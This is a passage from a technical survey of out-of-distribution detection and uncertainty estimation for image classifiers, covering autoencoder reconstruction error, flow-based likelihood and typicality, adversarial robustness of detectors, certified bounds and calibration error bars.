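Bouman and Heskes next trained an image autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7, with a code of two numbers. They decoded a grid of points in the code space into images and fed each image back through the autoencoder. One image, decoded from a point outside the region of the training codes, shared some features with the digits but was not a recognisable digit. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47, so any threshold that accepts even one training image would also accept this one.

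A second autoencoder, trained on 0 and 1, copied a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while its lowest error on a training image was 1.61. Images from another low-error region, at the edge of the 1s, were slanted 1s, which a user would want the detector to accept. The autoencoder's ability to generalise can therefore be useful, as with the slanted 1s, or harmful, as with the blend.

The size of these gaps is partly due to how the images were made. A decoded image contains only what its two-number code can express, while a real digit has details that the code cannot store. In a linear autoencoder, every decoded image has a reconstruction error of exactly zero. The experiment proves that undetectable non-digits exist, but not that a camera or scanner would often produce one.

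Tests on real digits better show how often the check fails in practice. Yamaç and colleagues rebuilt the autoencoder trained on 4, 5 and 7 and tested it on the other seven digits. Its reconstruction error was useful for detecting them, with an AUROC of 86.6%, but many unfamiliar digits still had lower errors than some familiar ones.

Bouman and Heskes found that the failure also depended on the random starting weights and on which digits they chose as familiar. Regions of low error could vanish after one epoch (a pass through the training data) and return after the next. A developer who has only familiar data cannot tell from a low training error whether a particular autoencoder is affected. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for well-copied anomalies before use, with a grid for small codes and gradient-based optimisation for larger ones. Such a search can miss anomalies, so finding none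 does not rule them out.

### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed other reasons why autoencoders copy unfamiliar inputs. One is that some inputs are easy to copy. Zhou's example is an all-zero image, which an autoencoder without constant terms returns perfectly whatever data it was trained on. A second is that networks respond weakly to unfamiliar inputs, and small values keep the error small. A third is that natural images share low-level features such as edges and smooth patches, so learning to copy one collection helps with another. A fourth is that the autoencoder has learned to copy any input.

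*Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021) reports results that help to distinguish between these explanations. The table gives the AUROC for an ordinary autoencoder and for the paper's normalised autoencoder, a fix described below.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| All digits except 1 | the digit 1 | 13.1% | 91.9% |
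| All digits except 9 | the digit 9 | 53.7% | 93.4% |
| All digits except 8 | the digit 8 | 90.2% | 92.9% |
| All digits | plain grey | 93.4% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | plain grey | 0.6% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | house numbers | 17.5% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | random noise | 100% | 100% |

An AUROC of 17.5% means that the autoencoder usually copied house numbers better than new photographs of the kind it was trained on. Shared features could explain an AUROC near 50%, where it copies both equally well, but not one this low. Simplicity can explain the better copies, since a house number usually has less detail than a photograph of a dog. Simplicity also fits the result for plain grey.

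Blurring is a cleaner test because it removes detail without changing what a photograph shows. Yamaç and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, which adds a probability model of the codes, on sharp photographs. In one test set, its squared error was almost nine times as large on the sharp originals as on the most strongly blurred versions. Across seven blur tests, the AUROC averaged 13.3%.

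Simplicity does not explain every case. A 9 is no simpler than most other digits, yet the autoencoder trained without 9s barely separated them from the other digits. Yoon and colleagues point out that a 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9, which suggests that the autoencoder can also copy inputs that fall between the groups it was trained on.

The explanation that an autoencoder has learned to copy any input is more plausible when its code is wide. Bouman and Heskes encoded each image as two numbers, far too few to copy arbitrary images, and the failure still occurred. The autoencoders in the table detected random noise perfectly, so they had not learned to copy everything. With a three-number code for two-number inputs, Yoon and colleagues' autoencoder did copy almost everything. Yamaç and colleagues' ordinary autoencoder copied both sharp and heavily blurred photographs almost perfectly,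 with a typical pixel error below 0.1% of the brightness range, and its AUROC for detecting blur was only 56.8%.

Weak responses matter mainly when the autoencoder copies a classifier's features instead of pixels. They cannot explain the zero error at (1000, 1000), because the values there are very large. The four explanations and the two geometric failures therefore apply to different inputs and designs, and a fix for one may not fix the others.

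### Adding a distance between codes

An input far out on the learned plane has an unusual code even if its copy is perfect. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, therefore add a second term to the score:

score = error / s₁ + D / s₂

D is the Mahalanobis distance from the new code to the average training code, so it measures distance in each direction relative to the usual variation in that direction. The constants s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two terms on held-out familiar inputs, and they keep either term from dominating. The extra computation is small.

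Each autoencoder was trained on one digit, and the other nine were treated as unfamiliar. The combined score raised AUROC for eight of the ten digits, including from 86.1% to 91.2% for 3s and from 77.8% to 83.6% for 8s. For 5s, it lowered AUROC from 92.0% to 80.2%.

The distance helped most when the code was wide. With 2 as the familiar digit, widening the code from 4 to 64 numbers lowered the AUROC of the error alone from 90.0% to 69.6%, while the AUROC of the combined score rose from 91.8% to 93.7%. At 798 numbers, enough to store every pixel, the combined score's AUROC fell to 59.9%.

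These tests used one familiar group at a time, which suits measuring distance from a single average. Suppose instead that two familiar groups have one-number codes centred at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The average code is 0 and the overall standard deviation is 2.24. A code of 1000 has a distance of 447, so the detector catches it. But an unfamiliar input halfway between the groups has a distance of 0, lower than the 0.89 at the centre of either group, so the added term makes it look safer.

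Measuring the distance to the nearest group would avoid that error, but Denouden and colleagues left the case of multiple familiar classes to later work. Bouman and Heskes object more generally that anomalies can have codes close to those of familiar data, in which case no distance between codes will separate them.

### Copying features layer by layer

Zhou's method copies the classifier's features and scores the copies with a normalised distance. It also splits the check into stages. A linear layer turns the features into logits, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. One decoder recovers the features from the logits and another recovers the logits from the probabilities. The final score is the product of three terms, one for each decoder's error and one for the largest probability, so it relies partly on the classifier's confidence.

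Zhou made the changes one at a time, using CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. The table gives the FPR95 for two sets of unfamiliar images.

| Version | TinyImageNet crops | iSUN scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the image | 42.0% | 52.5% |
| Copy the features, ordinary distance | 99.5% | 66.4% |
| Copy the features, normalised distance | 5.9% | 26.0% |
| Also use class labels to restrict the code | 3.0% | 22.4% |
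| Also check layer by layer | 1.5% | 9.0% |

The second row supports the explanation based on weak responses. Copying features with an ordinary distance made detection much worse, but correcting for the features' length more than made up for the drop. The FPR95 of 0.2% reported for this method on the TinyImageNet crops comes from a variant with an AUROC of only 91.3%, compared with 99.4% for the version in the last row.

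The method works best when the classifier is extremely confident on familiar images, so Zhou trained the classifiers without weight decay. On CIFAR-100, this lowered a WideResNet's accuracy from 78% to 77% and a DenseNet's from 77% to 72%. The DenseNet also had a much higher FPR95 on the TinyImageNet crops, at 14.8%. A developer could keep a finished classifier's accuracy by not retraining it, but Zhou found that detection was then usually somewhat worse.

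### Restricting what the autoencoder can copy

Memory modules limit the decoder to what the network has stored about familiar data, so the reconstruction of an unfamiliar input should resemble familiar data and have a large error. The best-known example is MemAE, which Gong and colleagues proposed in 2019. The drawback of memory modules is that new inputs of a familiar kind may also match the stored patterns poorly. Bouman and Heskes describe the loss of copying ability as severe and note that the network becomes harder to train.

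Yoon and colleagues could not test MemAE because its training code was unavailable, so they used a VQ-VAE, which also has a limited set of stored codes. The VQ-VAE had an average AUROC of 73.6% over ten tests that each left out one digit, against 67.7% for an ordinary autoencoder. In a comparison by Yamaç and colleagues that treated one CIFAR-10 class at a time as familiar, MemAE had an average AUROC of 58.5%, about the same as a variational autoencoder's.

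The normalised autoencoder averaged 95.5% on the left-out digits. It turns the reconstruction error into a probability density:

p(x) = exp(−error(x) / T) / Ω

Here T is a positive constant, and Ω is the integral of the numerator over all possible inputs, which makes the density integrate to one. The formula does not give a valid density for the linear autoencoder with zero error along an infinite line, because Ω would be infinite. For Ω to be finite, the error must rise somewhere along the line.

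Training makes the familiar data as likely as possible under this density. Each step lowers the error on training inputs and raises it on inputs sampled from the model's own density. If the autoencoder copies an unfamiliar input well, that input has a high density, so the sampler should eventually produce it, and training then raises its error. After training, the score is still the reconstruction error, because Ω is the same for every input.

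The method's drawback is that every training step requires sampling. Standard shortcuts barely helped, with average AUROCs of 67.9% and 68.2%. Yoon and colleagues' sampler first searches the code space for images with low error, then refines them in pixel space. In shorter tests with 9 as the unfamiliar digit, the AUROC was 94.5% with 50 epochs of ordinary training beforehand and 55.2% without it. Replacing the spherical code space with an ordinary one lowered the AUROC from 95.7% to 66.2%. Yoon and colleagues also used a separate set of unfamiliar images to choose the settings.

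A less demanding approach is to make unfamiliar inputs by altering familiar ones. Yamaç and colleagues train the autoencoder to return the original and keep its output at least a minimum distance from the altered version. On the 4, 5 and 7 task, their best system raised the AUROC from 86.6% to 92.9%. But widening the code from two numbers to nine accounted for 2.7 of those 6.3 points, and the new training rule alone added only 0.4. Most of the remaining gain came after they added a second autoencoder for the codes and a penalty that favours sparse codes.

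The rule helped more with damaged photographs, raising the average AUROC from 50.4% to 92.9%. Training included artificial blur and noise but no rain or underwater images, and the autoencoder still detected both well. The method's guarantee covers only inputs close to the alterations used in training, so detection of other inputs has to be tested.

### Why an explicit density does not settle the matter

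It might seem better to drop reconstruction error and estimate the density of the training data directly. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can fail in much the same way. They used Glow, a normalising flow. A flow is an invertible network that turns an image x into an equally long list of numbers z, and training makes z approximately standard normal for familiar images. The density of an image is then

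log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det J|

where J contains the derivatives of z with respect to x, and the last term corrects for how the network stretches or compresses space.

Likelihood is given here in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of colour values, so lower means likelier. After training on CIFAR-10, Glow averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 on images of house numbers, which it had not been trained on. Over 3,072 colour values, that difference adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. Images of a single constant colour were likelier still, at 0.59. A PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder also assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers, and averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference.

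Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to the spread of pixel values. House numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have similar average images, but house numbers vary less around that average. Under a bell-shaped density, points closer to the centre have higher likelihood, whatever they depict. As this explanation predicts, making images greyer raised their likelihood, and a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images higher likelihood. The explanation relies on an approximate calculation for a simplified form of Glow, in which the stretching term is the same for every image.

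Yoon and colleagues blame these particular models rather than likelihood itself, because their normalised autoencoder also defines a density and detected house numbers with an AUROC of 92.0%. The comparison supports their point about the choice of model, but even an exact density would leave two problems.

First, density depends on how we record the input. Suppose the logarithm u of a measurement x has a standard normal distribution. The density of u is 0.40 at u = 0 and 0.24 at u = −1, so the first value looks more familiar. These values correspond to x = 1 and x = 0.37, where the density of x is 0.40 and 0.66, so changing the scale alone reverses the order. An input that is impossible under the training distribution has zero density on either scale, so the problem affects how we rank rare inputs but not whether we exclude impossible ones.

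Second, the point of highest density need not resemble any sample. Almost all samples from a standard normal distribution with d components lie about √d from the centre, which is 55.4 for d = 3,072. The density at the centre is e¹⁵³⁶ times higher than at that distance, yet samples practically never fall near the centre. A detector that rejects only low-density inputs would accept the centre as the most familiar input.

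### Typicality tests and penalties

A typicality test addresses the second problem by rejecting inputs for which the length of z is far from √d. It can still accept very strange inputs, such as one whose z has one component of 55.4 and 3,071 zeros. This z has the right length, but a component 55 standard deviations from the mean should never occur.

A related test compares the likelihood of a small batch of images with the usual value for familiar data. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) reports that this test could not separate CIFAR images from faces when it used a Glow model trained on photographs of faces. The CIFAR images were even closer to the usual value than new faces were, so any threshold that rejected the CIFAR images would also have rejected the faces. The two sets overlapped less for a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder.

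Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022) combine typicality with reconstruction error in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*. A flow is invertible, so turning an image into z and back should return it exactly. In practice, computers round numbers, and the rounding errors grow where the network greatly stretches distances. Osada and colleagues argue that this happens more for unfamiliar images, and they use the resulting reconstruction error as a score.

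Their penalty shifts z before the flow turns it back into an image. The size of the shift is

λ · ((‖z‖ − √d) / √d)²

where ‖z‖ is the length of z and λ is a constant chosen by experiment. For a flow trained on TinyImageNet, √d is 110.85 and a typical face photograph has a length of 116.81. With λ = 100, the shift is 0.29, which increases the reconstruction error. An image with a length of exactly 110.85 gets no shift.

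The next table shows the AUROC averaged over the unfamiliar photograph collections in their tests, excluding noise and deliberately altered images. The tests used five such collections for CIFAR-10 and four for TinyImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder's error | 63.2% | 23.1% |
| Classifier's confidence | 87.6% | 75.4% |
| Typicality test alone | 88.1% | 98.6% |
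| Flow's error, no penalty | 94.6% | 57.6% |
| Flow's error with penalty | 96.0% | 97.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the flow's error already performed well, and the penalty added little. On TinyImageNet, the penalty accounted for nearly all of the performance, and the typicality test, which uses no reconstruction, did slightly better. The combination was the only score that did well on both datasets, which is useful when the type of unfamiliar image isn't known in advance.

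Osada and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty cannot help with inputs whose z has a typical length. Their method also requires training a flow on the familiar images. They did not test it on house numbers or images of a constant colour, the two cases that Nalisnick and colleagues had found difficult for Glow.

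## Inputs chosen to mislead the classifier

An adversarial input is one that someone selects for the error it causes, unlike blurred photographs, unknown digits and house numbers, which come from sources unrelated to the classifier's weaknesses. Researchers usually make one by changing an ordinary image slightly, for example by at most 8/255 for each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a person still sees the same object.

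### Average and worst-case guarantees

Good average results on a test set, whether its images are familiar or not, do not bound the error rate on inputs chosen by an attacker. Suppose that for every photograph, one in a billion of the allowed changes produces a confident wrong answer. A test on 10,000 randomly changed photographs would almost certainly find no failures, even though every photograph has a change that causes one. A worst-case guarantee covers every allowed change, including any that an attacker would choose.

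Random and worst-case changes of the same size can have very different effects when an input has many components. Suppose a classifier's logit gap depends linearly and equally strongly on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image. If every value moves up or down at random by the same amount, most of the effects cancel. The most harmful change of that size moves the gap √3072, or about 55, times as far as a random one typically does. If random noise typically moves the gap by 0.1, the worst change moves it by 5.5, which is enough to reduce a gap of 4 to −1.5 and change the classifier's answer.

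Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, use a worst-case version of AUROC. For a score h, a random familiar input x and a random unfamiliar input z,

worst-case AUROC = P[ h(x) > max h(z′) ]

where z′ ranges over all allowed changes to z. In an earlier example, familiar inputs with scores of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60 and unfamiliar ones with 0.95 and 0.50 gave an AUROC of 67%. If the allowed changes can raise the last two scores to 1.00 and 0.95, only one of the six pairs is still in the right order, and the worst-case AUROC is 17%. This measure takes the worst change to each image but still averages over images. Meinke and colleagues note that taking the worst image as well would be uninformative, because a single unfamiliar image with high confidence would bring the result close to zero.

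### A wrong answer with a logit gap of 12

Suppose an altered image makes the two-class classifier of the running example choose the wrong class with a logit gap of 12. After scaling with T = 1.82, its confidence is

1 / (1 + exp(−12/1.82)) = 0.9986

Familiar images have a confidence of 90%, so this wrong answer appears more reliable than any of them. A different temperature would not help, because with two classes the confidence of the chosen class never falls below 50%. A rule that rejects abnormally large gaps would catch this image, but it would accept a wrong answer with a gap of 4.

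The input gradient doesn't help detect these inputs either, because the factor p(1 − p) normally makes it almost zero. Without temperature scaling, this factor is 0.000006 at this gap.

For reconstruction error, let rᵢ be the difference between the original image and its copy at value i, and let δᵢ be the change to that value. If the copy stays the same, the new MSE is

(1/d) Σ rᵢ² + (2/d) Σ rᵢδᵢ + (1/d) Σ δᵢ²

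With changes of at most 8/255, the last term is at most 0.00098. The middle (cross) term can be larger. Suppose the copy is off by 0.1 at every value, so that the original MSE is 0.01. The cross term then lies between −0.0063 and 0.0063. If the change is unrelated to the existing errors, this term is close to zero and the MSE rises to about 0.011 at most. A change that adds to every error can raise the MSE to 0.0173. One that opposes every error can lower it to 0.0047, which makes the altered image look more familiar than the original.

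In practice, altering the input also changes the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. If the reconstruction changes in exactly the same way as the input, the error stays the same, and if it changes by more, the error can rise noticeably. An attacker who is not limited to small changes can also use other inputs, such as points far from the training data that some autoencoders reconstruct with zero error.

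### Detecting fixed adversarial images

Some gradient and reconstruction scores flag adversarial images when the images are fixed in advance. Osada and colleagues altered 1,024 CIFAR-10 test images with two standard attacks, PGD and CW, at two settings each. The classifier still classified 5.6% of the images correctly under the milder PGD setting, and none under the other three settings. The table gives the AUROC for separating altered images from ordinary ones.

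| Score | PGD, up to 2/256 | PGD, up to 8/256 | CW, weaker setting | CW, stronger setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | 23.9% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary autoencoder's error | 50.7% | 61.8% | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| Typicality test alone | 75.2% | 99.0% | 51.1% | 54.2% |
| Flow's error with penalty | 92.2% | 99.9% | 95.0% | 95.2% |

An AUROC of 0.0% means that every altered image had higher confidence than every ordinary one, as in the example with a gap of 12. Confidence worked well only for the weaker CW images, probably because they lay just across the class boundary, where confidence is low. The autoencoder performed close to chance in three columns, as the MSE calculation suggests it would when the changes are small.

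The typicality test failed on the CW images because the flow mapped them to vectors z of almost the usual length. Osada and colleagues split z into two parts and found that the deviations in the two parts cancelled out in the total. The flow's reconstruction error uses every component of z, and it detected these images even without the penalty.

*GIT* (Lust and Condurache, 2023) smooths the image with several filters and an autoencoder, then measures how strongly the network's output on each smoothed copy contradicts its original answer. It does this by computing the size of the gradient with respect to each layer's weights, with the original answer as the label. A small classifier combines the results. The paper tested the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house-number and ImageNet test images altered by four standard attacks, FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and CW, except that ImageNet had no DeepFool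 images. Each attack was just strong enough to fool the network on about half the altered images, and the detector had to separate these from the altered images that the network still classified correctly.

For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC was between 94% and 99% on all four attacks, compared with 57% to 68% for GradNorm. Although the detector was trained only on FGSM images, it also worked on the other three attacks. It still needed adversarial examples in its training data. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, training the detector only on ordinary correct and wrong answers lowered its AUROC on DeepFool images from 92% to 17%.

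Good results on fixed adversarial images often do not hold for inputs chosen to evade the detector. Osada and colleagues acknowledge that their score would have difficulty with images that stay close to the training data and have a typical z.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a theoretical reason for caution. Suppose a detector accepts ordinary images, which the classifier labels correctly, and rejects every altered version within a distance ε that the classifier gets wrong. The detector then yields a robust classifier for changes of up to ε/2:

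1. Take an image that someone has altered by at most ε/2.
2. Search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts. The unaltered original is in this range, so the search succeeds.
3. Return the class of the accepted image. It lies within ε of the original, so its class must be correct.

The search takes far too much computation for practical use, but it provides a check on published claims. Of 14 published detectors Tramèr examined, 12 had reported results that would imply a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. This makes the reported robustness of those 12 detectors hard to believe, though it does not prove that they fail.

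### Does a separate score make the search harder?

All these scores can be attacked, but confidence is arguably especially exposed. Any search for an input with a high probability for some class also raises the confidence, because the two are the same number. The search therefore passes the uncertainty check without targeting it. The argument also applies to temperature-scaled confidence. Even without an attacker, a program that searches for the input a classifier rates most highly can end up with a strange image.

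If the uncertainty is computed separately from the classifier's output, a misleading input must both fool the classifier and receive a low uncertainty score. This makes the search for such an input harder only if few of the inputs that fool the classifier also score low. A separate score that rejects 99% of the changes that fool the classifier performs very well on a random sample of them, but a search needs to find only one of the remaining 1%. The reconstruction error of an ordinary autoencoder is even easier to evade, since many small changes to the input hardly affect it.

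In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) compare two scores on ordinarily trained classifiers, the confidence and the Mahalanobis distance between an image's features and those of the training data. They attacked each score directly, changing both familiar and unfamiliar images by up to 8/255.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Confidence: AUROC before, after | Feature distance: AUROC before, after |
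|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9%, 0.0% | 88.5%, 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 91.8%, 1.4% | 99.1%, 0.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4%, 0.2% | 75.0%, 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 71.4%, 3.6% | 98.4%, 0.6% |

Using a different score made almost no difference. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested a detector that compares an image's features with those of a few normal examples. The features come from the same network as the confidence, so the two are only partly separate. The detector's AUROC fell from above 75% to between 21% and 34% under attack. A defence raised it to between 59% and 76% with four normal examples, depending on the dataset.

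In both tests, the altered images had to fool only the detector. The tests show that using a score other than the classifier's confidence is not enough to protect against such images, but they do not measure how much harder it is to mislead a classifier and an independent detector at the same time.

### Training detectors on adversarial inputs

Adversarial training makes a detector more robust but usually somewhat worse on unaltered images. Mirzaei and Mathis used the confidence of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier to detect CIFAR-100 images, and the AUROC was 79.3% before an attack and 16.0% after it. Their detector, AROS, starts from such a classifier. It generates artificial unfamiliar features in regions where familiar ones are rare, then trains an extra stage to pull slightly altered features back towards the same point. On the same task, its AUROC was 88.2% before the attack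 and 80.1% after it. When they replaced the part of the training loss that encourages this stability with an ordinary loss, the AUROC after the attack fell to 17.6%.

Across 15 pairs of datasets, AROS averaged 82.0% on unaltered images and 74.0% under attack. VOS, a detector trained without adversarial inputs, averaged 88.1% on unaltered images and 2.8% under attack. A user who expects no attacks would do better with VOS.

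Mirzaei and Mathis measured their figures under particular attacks, and a stronger attack could lower them. This happened with two earlier adversarially trained detectors, ATOM and ACET, which Meinke and colleagues retested and found much less robust than previously reported.

### Certified bounds on confidence

A certificate is a proof that no allowed change to the input can push a score past a stated limit. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) obtains one with interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Suppose a unit computes 2a − b, where a is between 0.49 and 0.51 and b is between 0.29 and 0.31. Its output must lie between 2 × 0.49 − 0.31 = 0.67 and 2 × 0.51 − 0.29 = 0.73. Repeating this for every layer gives an upper limit on the confidence. The ranges tend to widen from layer to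 layer, which restricts the method to fairly shallow networks and limits their accuracy.

Meinke and colleagues avoid this cost with a detector called ProoD, in which a separate small network has the certificate. It estimates the probability q(x) that an input is familiar. If the main classifier gives class k the probability pₖ(x), the combined probability is

q(x) · pₖ(x) + (1 − q(x)) / K

where K is the number of classes. Since pₖ(x) is at most 1, the combined confidence is at most 1/K + q(x)(K − 1)/K. If there are ten classes and q cannot exceed 0.2 for any allowed change, the confidence cannot exceed 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28%, even if the attack drives the main classifier to 100%. Here a separate score does make the search harder, because it comes with a bound of its own.

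The next table uses CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data. The attack could change only the unfamiliar images, by up to 0.01 for each colour value. The worst-case AUROC is at least the guaranteed AUROC and at most the AUROC under attack, since a better attack might exist.

| Detector | Classifier accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
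|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier's confidence | 95.0% | 93.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Certified classifier (2020 method) | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| Small certified network alone | none | 72.6% | 66.4% | 65.6% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

The combination keeps the ordinary classifier's accuracy, but its guaranteed AUROC is only slightly better than guessing. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the guaranteed AUROC fell to 19.7%. Meinke and colleagues also found that no current method, including theirs, could give a useful guarantee for FPR95. Their method requires a collection of unfamiliar training images and a newly trained classifier, and it does not protect familiar images from attack.

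### Calibration under attack

An attack can ruin calibration without changing any predicted classes. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) raised an ImageNet classifier's ECE from 3.7% to 47.2% by changing each input value by at most 2/255. Every predicted class stayed the same, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack. An adversarially trained version was worse calibrated before the attack, with an ECE of 9.0%, but the attack raised it only to 13.5%.

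To bound this damage, Emde and colleagues start from two certificates for each input: the predicted class cannot change, and the confidence must stay between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The worst case for a right answer is l, and the worst case for a wrong answer is u. Take the running example after scaling, with 90% accuracy and 90% confidence, and suppose that l is 80% and u is 95%. The Brier score, here the mean squared difference between the confidence and 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, can rise from 0.09 to

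0.9 × (1 − 0.80)² + 0.1 × 0.95² = 0.126

The ECE can rise from zero to 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 27.5% if the two confidences fall in different bins. In general, each input's confidence can move between several bins, so Emde and colleagues search for the worst combination numerically. The search may miss the true maximum, so the resulting ECE figure is an approximation rather than a strict bound, while the bound on the Brier score is exact.

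The certificates come from smoothing, which averages the network's answers over many noisy copies of each image (100,000 in these experiments). The next table gives results for CIFAR-10. The radius is the Euclidean length of the change to the whole image, and certified accuracy is the share of images whose answer is correct and provably stays the same under any change up to that radius.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Worst-case ECE, adversarial training | Worst-case ECE, calibration training |
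|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.2% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 42.2% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

The last column shows results for networks trained further on inputs chosen to damage calibration. This helped at the larger radii, but the remaining errors are too large for the confidence to be much use. Even the largest radius is modest, since changing all 3,072 input values by 8/255 gives a change of length 1.74. On ImageNet, the extra training improved the results by only 1 to 2%.

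Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, propose a bound that applies to an already trained classifier and uses the input gradient. For each confidence bin, the limit on the calibration error within a radius R is

measured error + √( ln(2/α) / (2m) ) + L · R

where m is the number of images in the bin, α is the accepted chance of a sampling error, set to 0.05, and L is the largest gradient norm of the confidence among those images. With a measured error of 3%, 200 images, L = 0.5 and R = 0.1, the limit is 0.03 + 0.096 + 0.05, or 17.6%.

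They tested networks including two sizes of vision transformer and a ResNet-18 on 11 sets of medical images. On the eight sets whose test images resembled the calibration images, the limit held in 90% to 99% of bins for these three networks, while limits measured directly on altered images held in less than half. On the three sets with a distribution shift, the limit held in only 23% to 57% of bins for the ResNet-18.

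The limit relies on a first-order estimate, so it is not a strict guarantee. For the earlier input with a gap of 12 and a slope of 100, the term L · R allows the confidence to change by only 0.006 percentage points within a radius of 0.1, but the confidence can fall from almost 100% to 88%. The formula also has no term for answers that an attack changes from right to wrong.

Strict certificates also have a practical weakness, because the share of images they cover depends on the training run. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that certified robustness varied much more than accuracy between networks that differed only in their random seed. This variation was larger than most of the improvements that earlier papers had claimed for new methods, and networks with above-average robustness on one test set were not always above average on a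 second.

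## How uncertain the uncertainty estimates are

Temperature scaling, input gradients and reconstruction error each give one number per input, without an error bar. Suppose a classifier has a scaled confidence of 70% on each of three photographs. The first resembles 10,000 calibration images, of which the classifier got 7,000 right, so the chance that its new answer is right is very likely between 69% and 71%. The second resembles only ten, of which it got seven right, so the 95% interval for that chance is 35% to 93%. The third resembles no calibration images, so the calibration data don't narrow the range at all.

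A full error bar would have to include sampling error, which comes from fitting or testing on a limited number of examples, and error from distribution shift, which comes from using examples unlike the new inputs. Adding more examples of the same kind reduces only the sampling error.

### Error bars on the temperature

In the running example, every logit gap is 4 and the classifier is right on 90% of the calibration set. If that set has 500 inputs, the standard error of the accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or 1.3 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the accuracy is 87.4% to 92.6%. The fitted temperature T is 4 / ln(a / (1 − a)), where a is the accuracy, so the interval for T is about 1.6 to 2.1.

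In most classifiers the gaps vary and no such simple formula applies, but a bootstrap can give an interval. Each of 1,000 repetitions draws 500 inputs at random from the calibration set, allowing repeats, and fits T to them. The middle 95% of the fitted values form the interval, which in the running example is again about 1.6 to 2.1.

The blurred images needed a temperature of 4.72. A bootstrap sample would give that value only if its accuracy were 70%, 15 standard errors below 90%. The bootstrap resamples the calibration images, so it measures how much T varies between samples from the old source and misses the error due to blur. With 50,000 calibration inputs, the interval would narrow to 1.80–1.84 and still be far from 4.72.

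Fitting T to labels from the new source corrects the error from shift, but the fit is subject to sampling error. If the classifier is right on 11 of 16 blurred images, the fit gives T = 5.1. The 95% interval for the accuracy is 41% to 89%, so the interval for T runs from 1.9 to infinity. With 500 labelled blurred images and an accuracy of 70%, the interval for T is 3.8 to 6.0.

Showing that an old correction has failed takes even more labels than fitting a new one. Afrin and Shihab designed a test that compares accuracy and average confidence on the old and new tasks, with an allowance for sampling error. With 16 labels, the allowance was at least 44 percentage points for each average, so the test could not reject any correction. In simulations where they knew the true errors, the test detected only 13% of the corrections whose calibration error exceeded 10 points, even with 1,024 labels.

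### Error bars on the checks

Expected calibration error (ECE) is itself an estimate, and sampling error pushes it upward. Take a perfectly calibrated group of m predictions with confidence p. Its observed accuracy still varies around p, and the average size of the gap is about

0.8 · √(p(1 − p) / m)

When a classifier is perfectly calibrated, the accuracy in a bin of 100 predictions at 90% confidence differs from 90% by about 2.4 percentage points on average, because of sampling noise. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the absolute values of these gaps, so positive and negative gaps don't cancel. Ten such bins therefore give an expected ECE of about 2.4%, although the true calibration error is zero.

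The bias nearly disappears when the true error is large. If the true gap in a bin is 8 points, the observed accuracy almost always falls on the same side of the confidence as the true accuracy, so the average observed gap is also close to 8 points. A small test set therefore inflates the measured error of a well-calibrated classifier more than that of a badly calibrated one, which understates the difference between them. Wider bins reduce the bias because they contain more predictions, but overconfident and underconfident predictions can then cancel within a bin.

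Afrin and Shihab had only 24 test questions per task, which they split into four bins of six. A perfectly calibrated judge with a confidence of 70% would have an expected ECE of about 15%. They used the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood as their main measures and treated the ECE as secondary.

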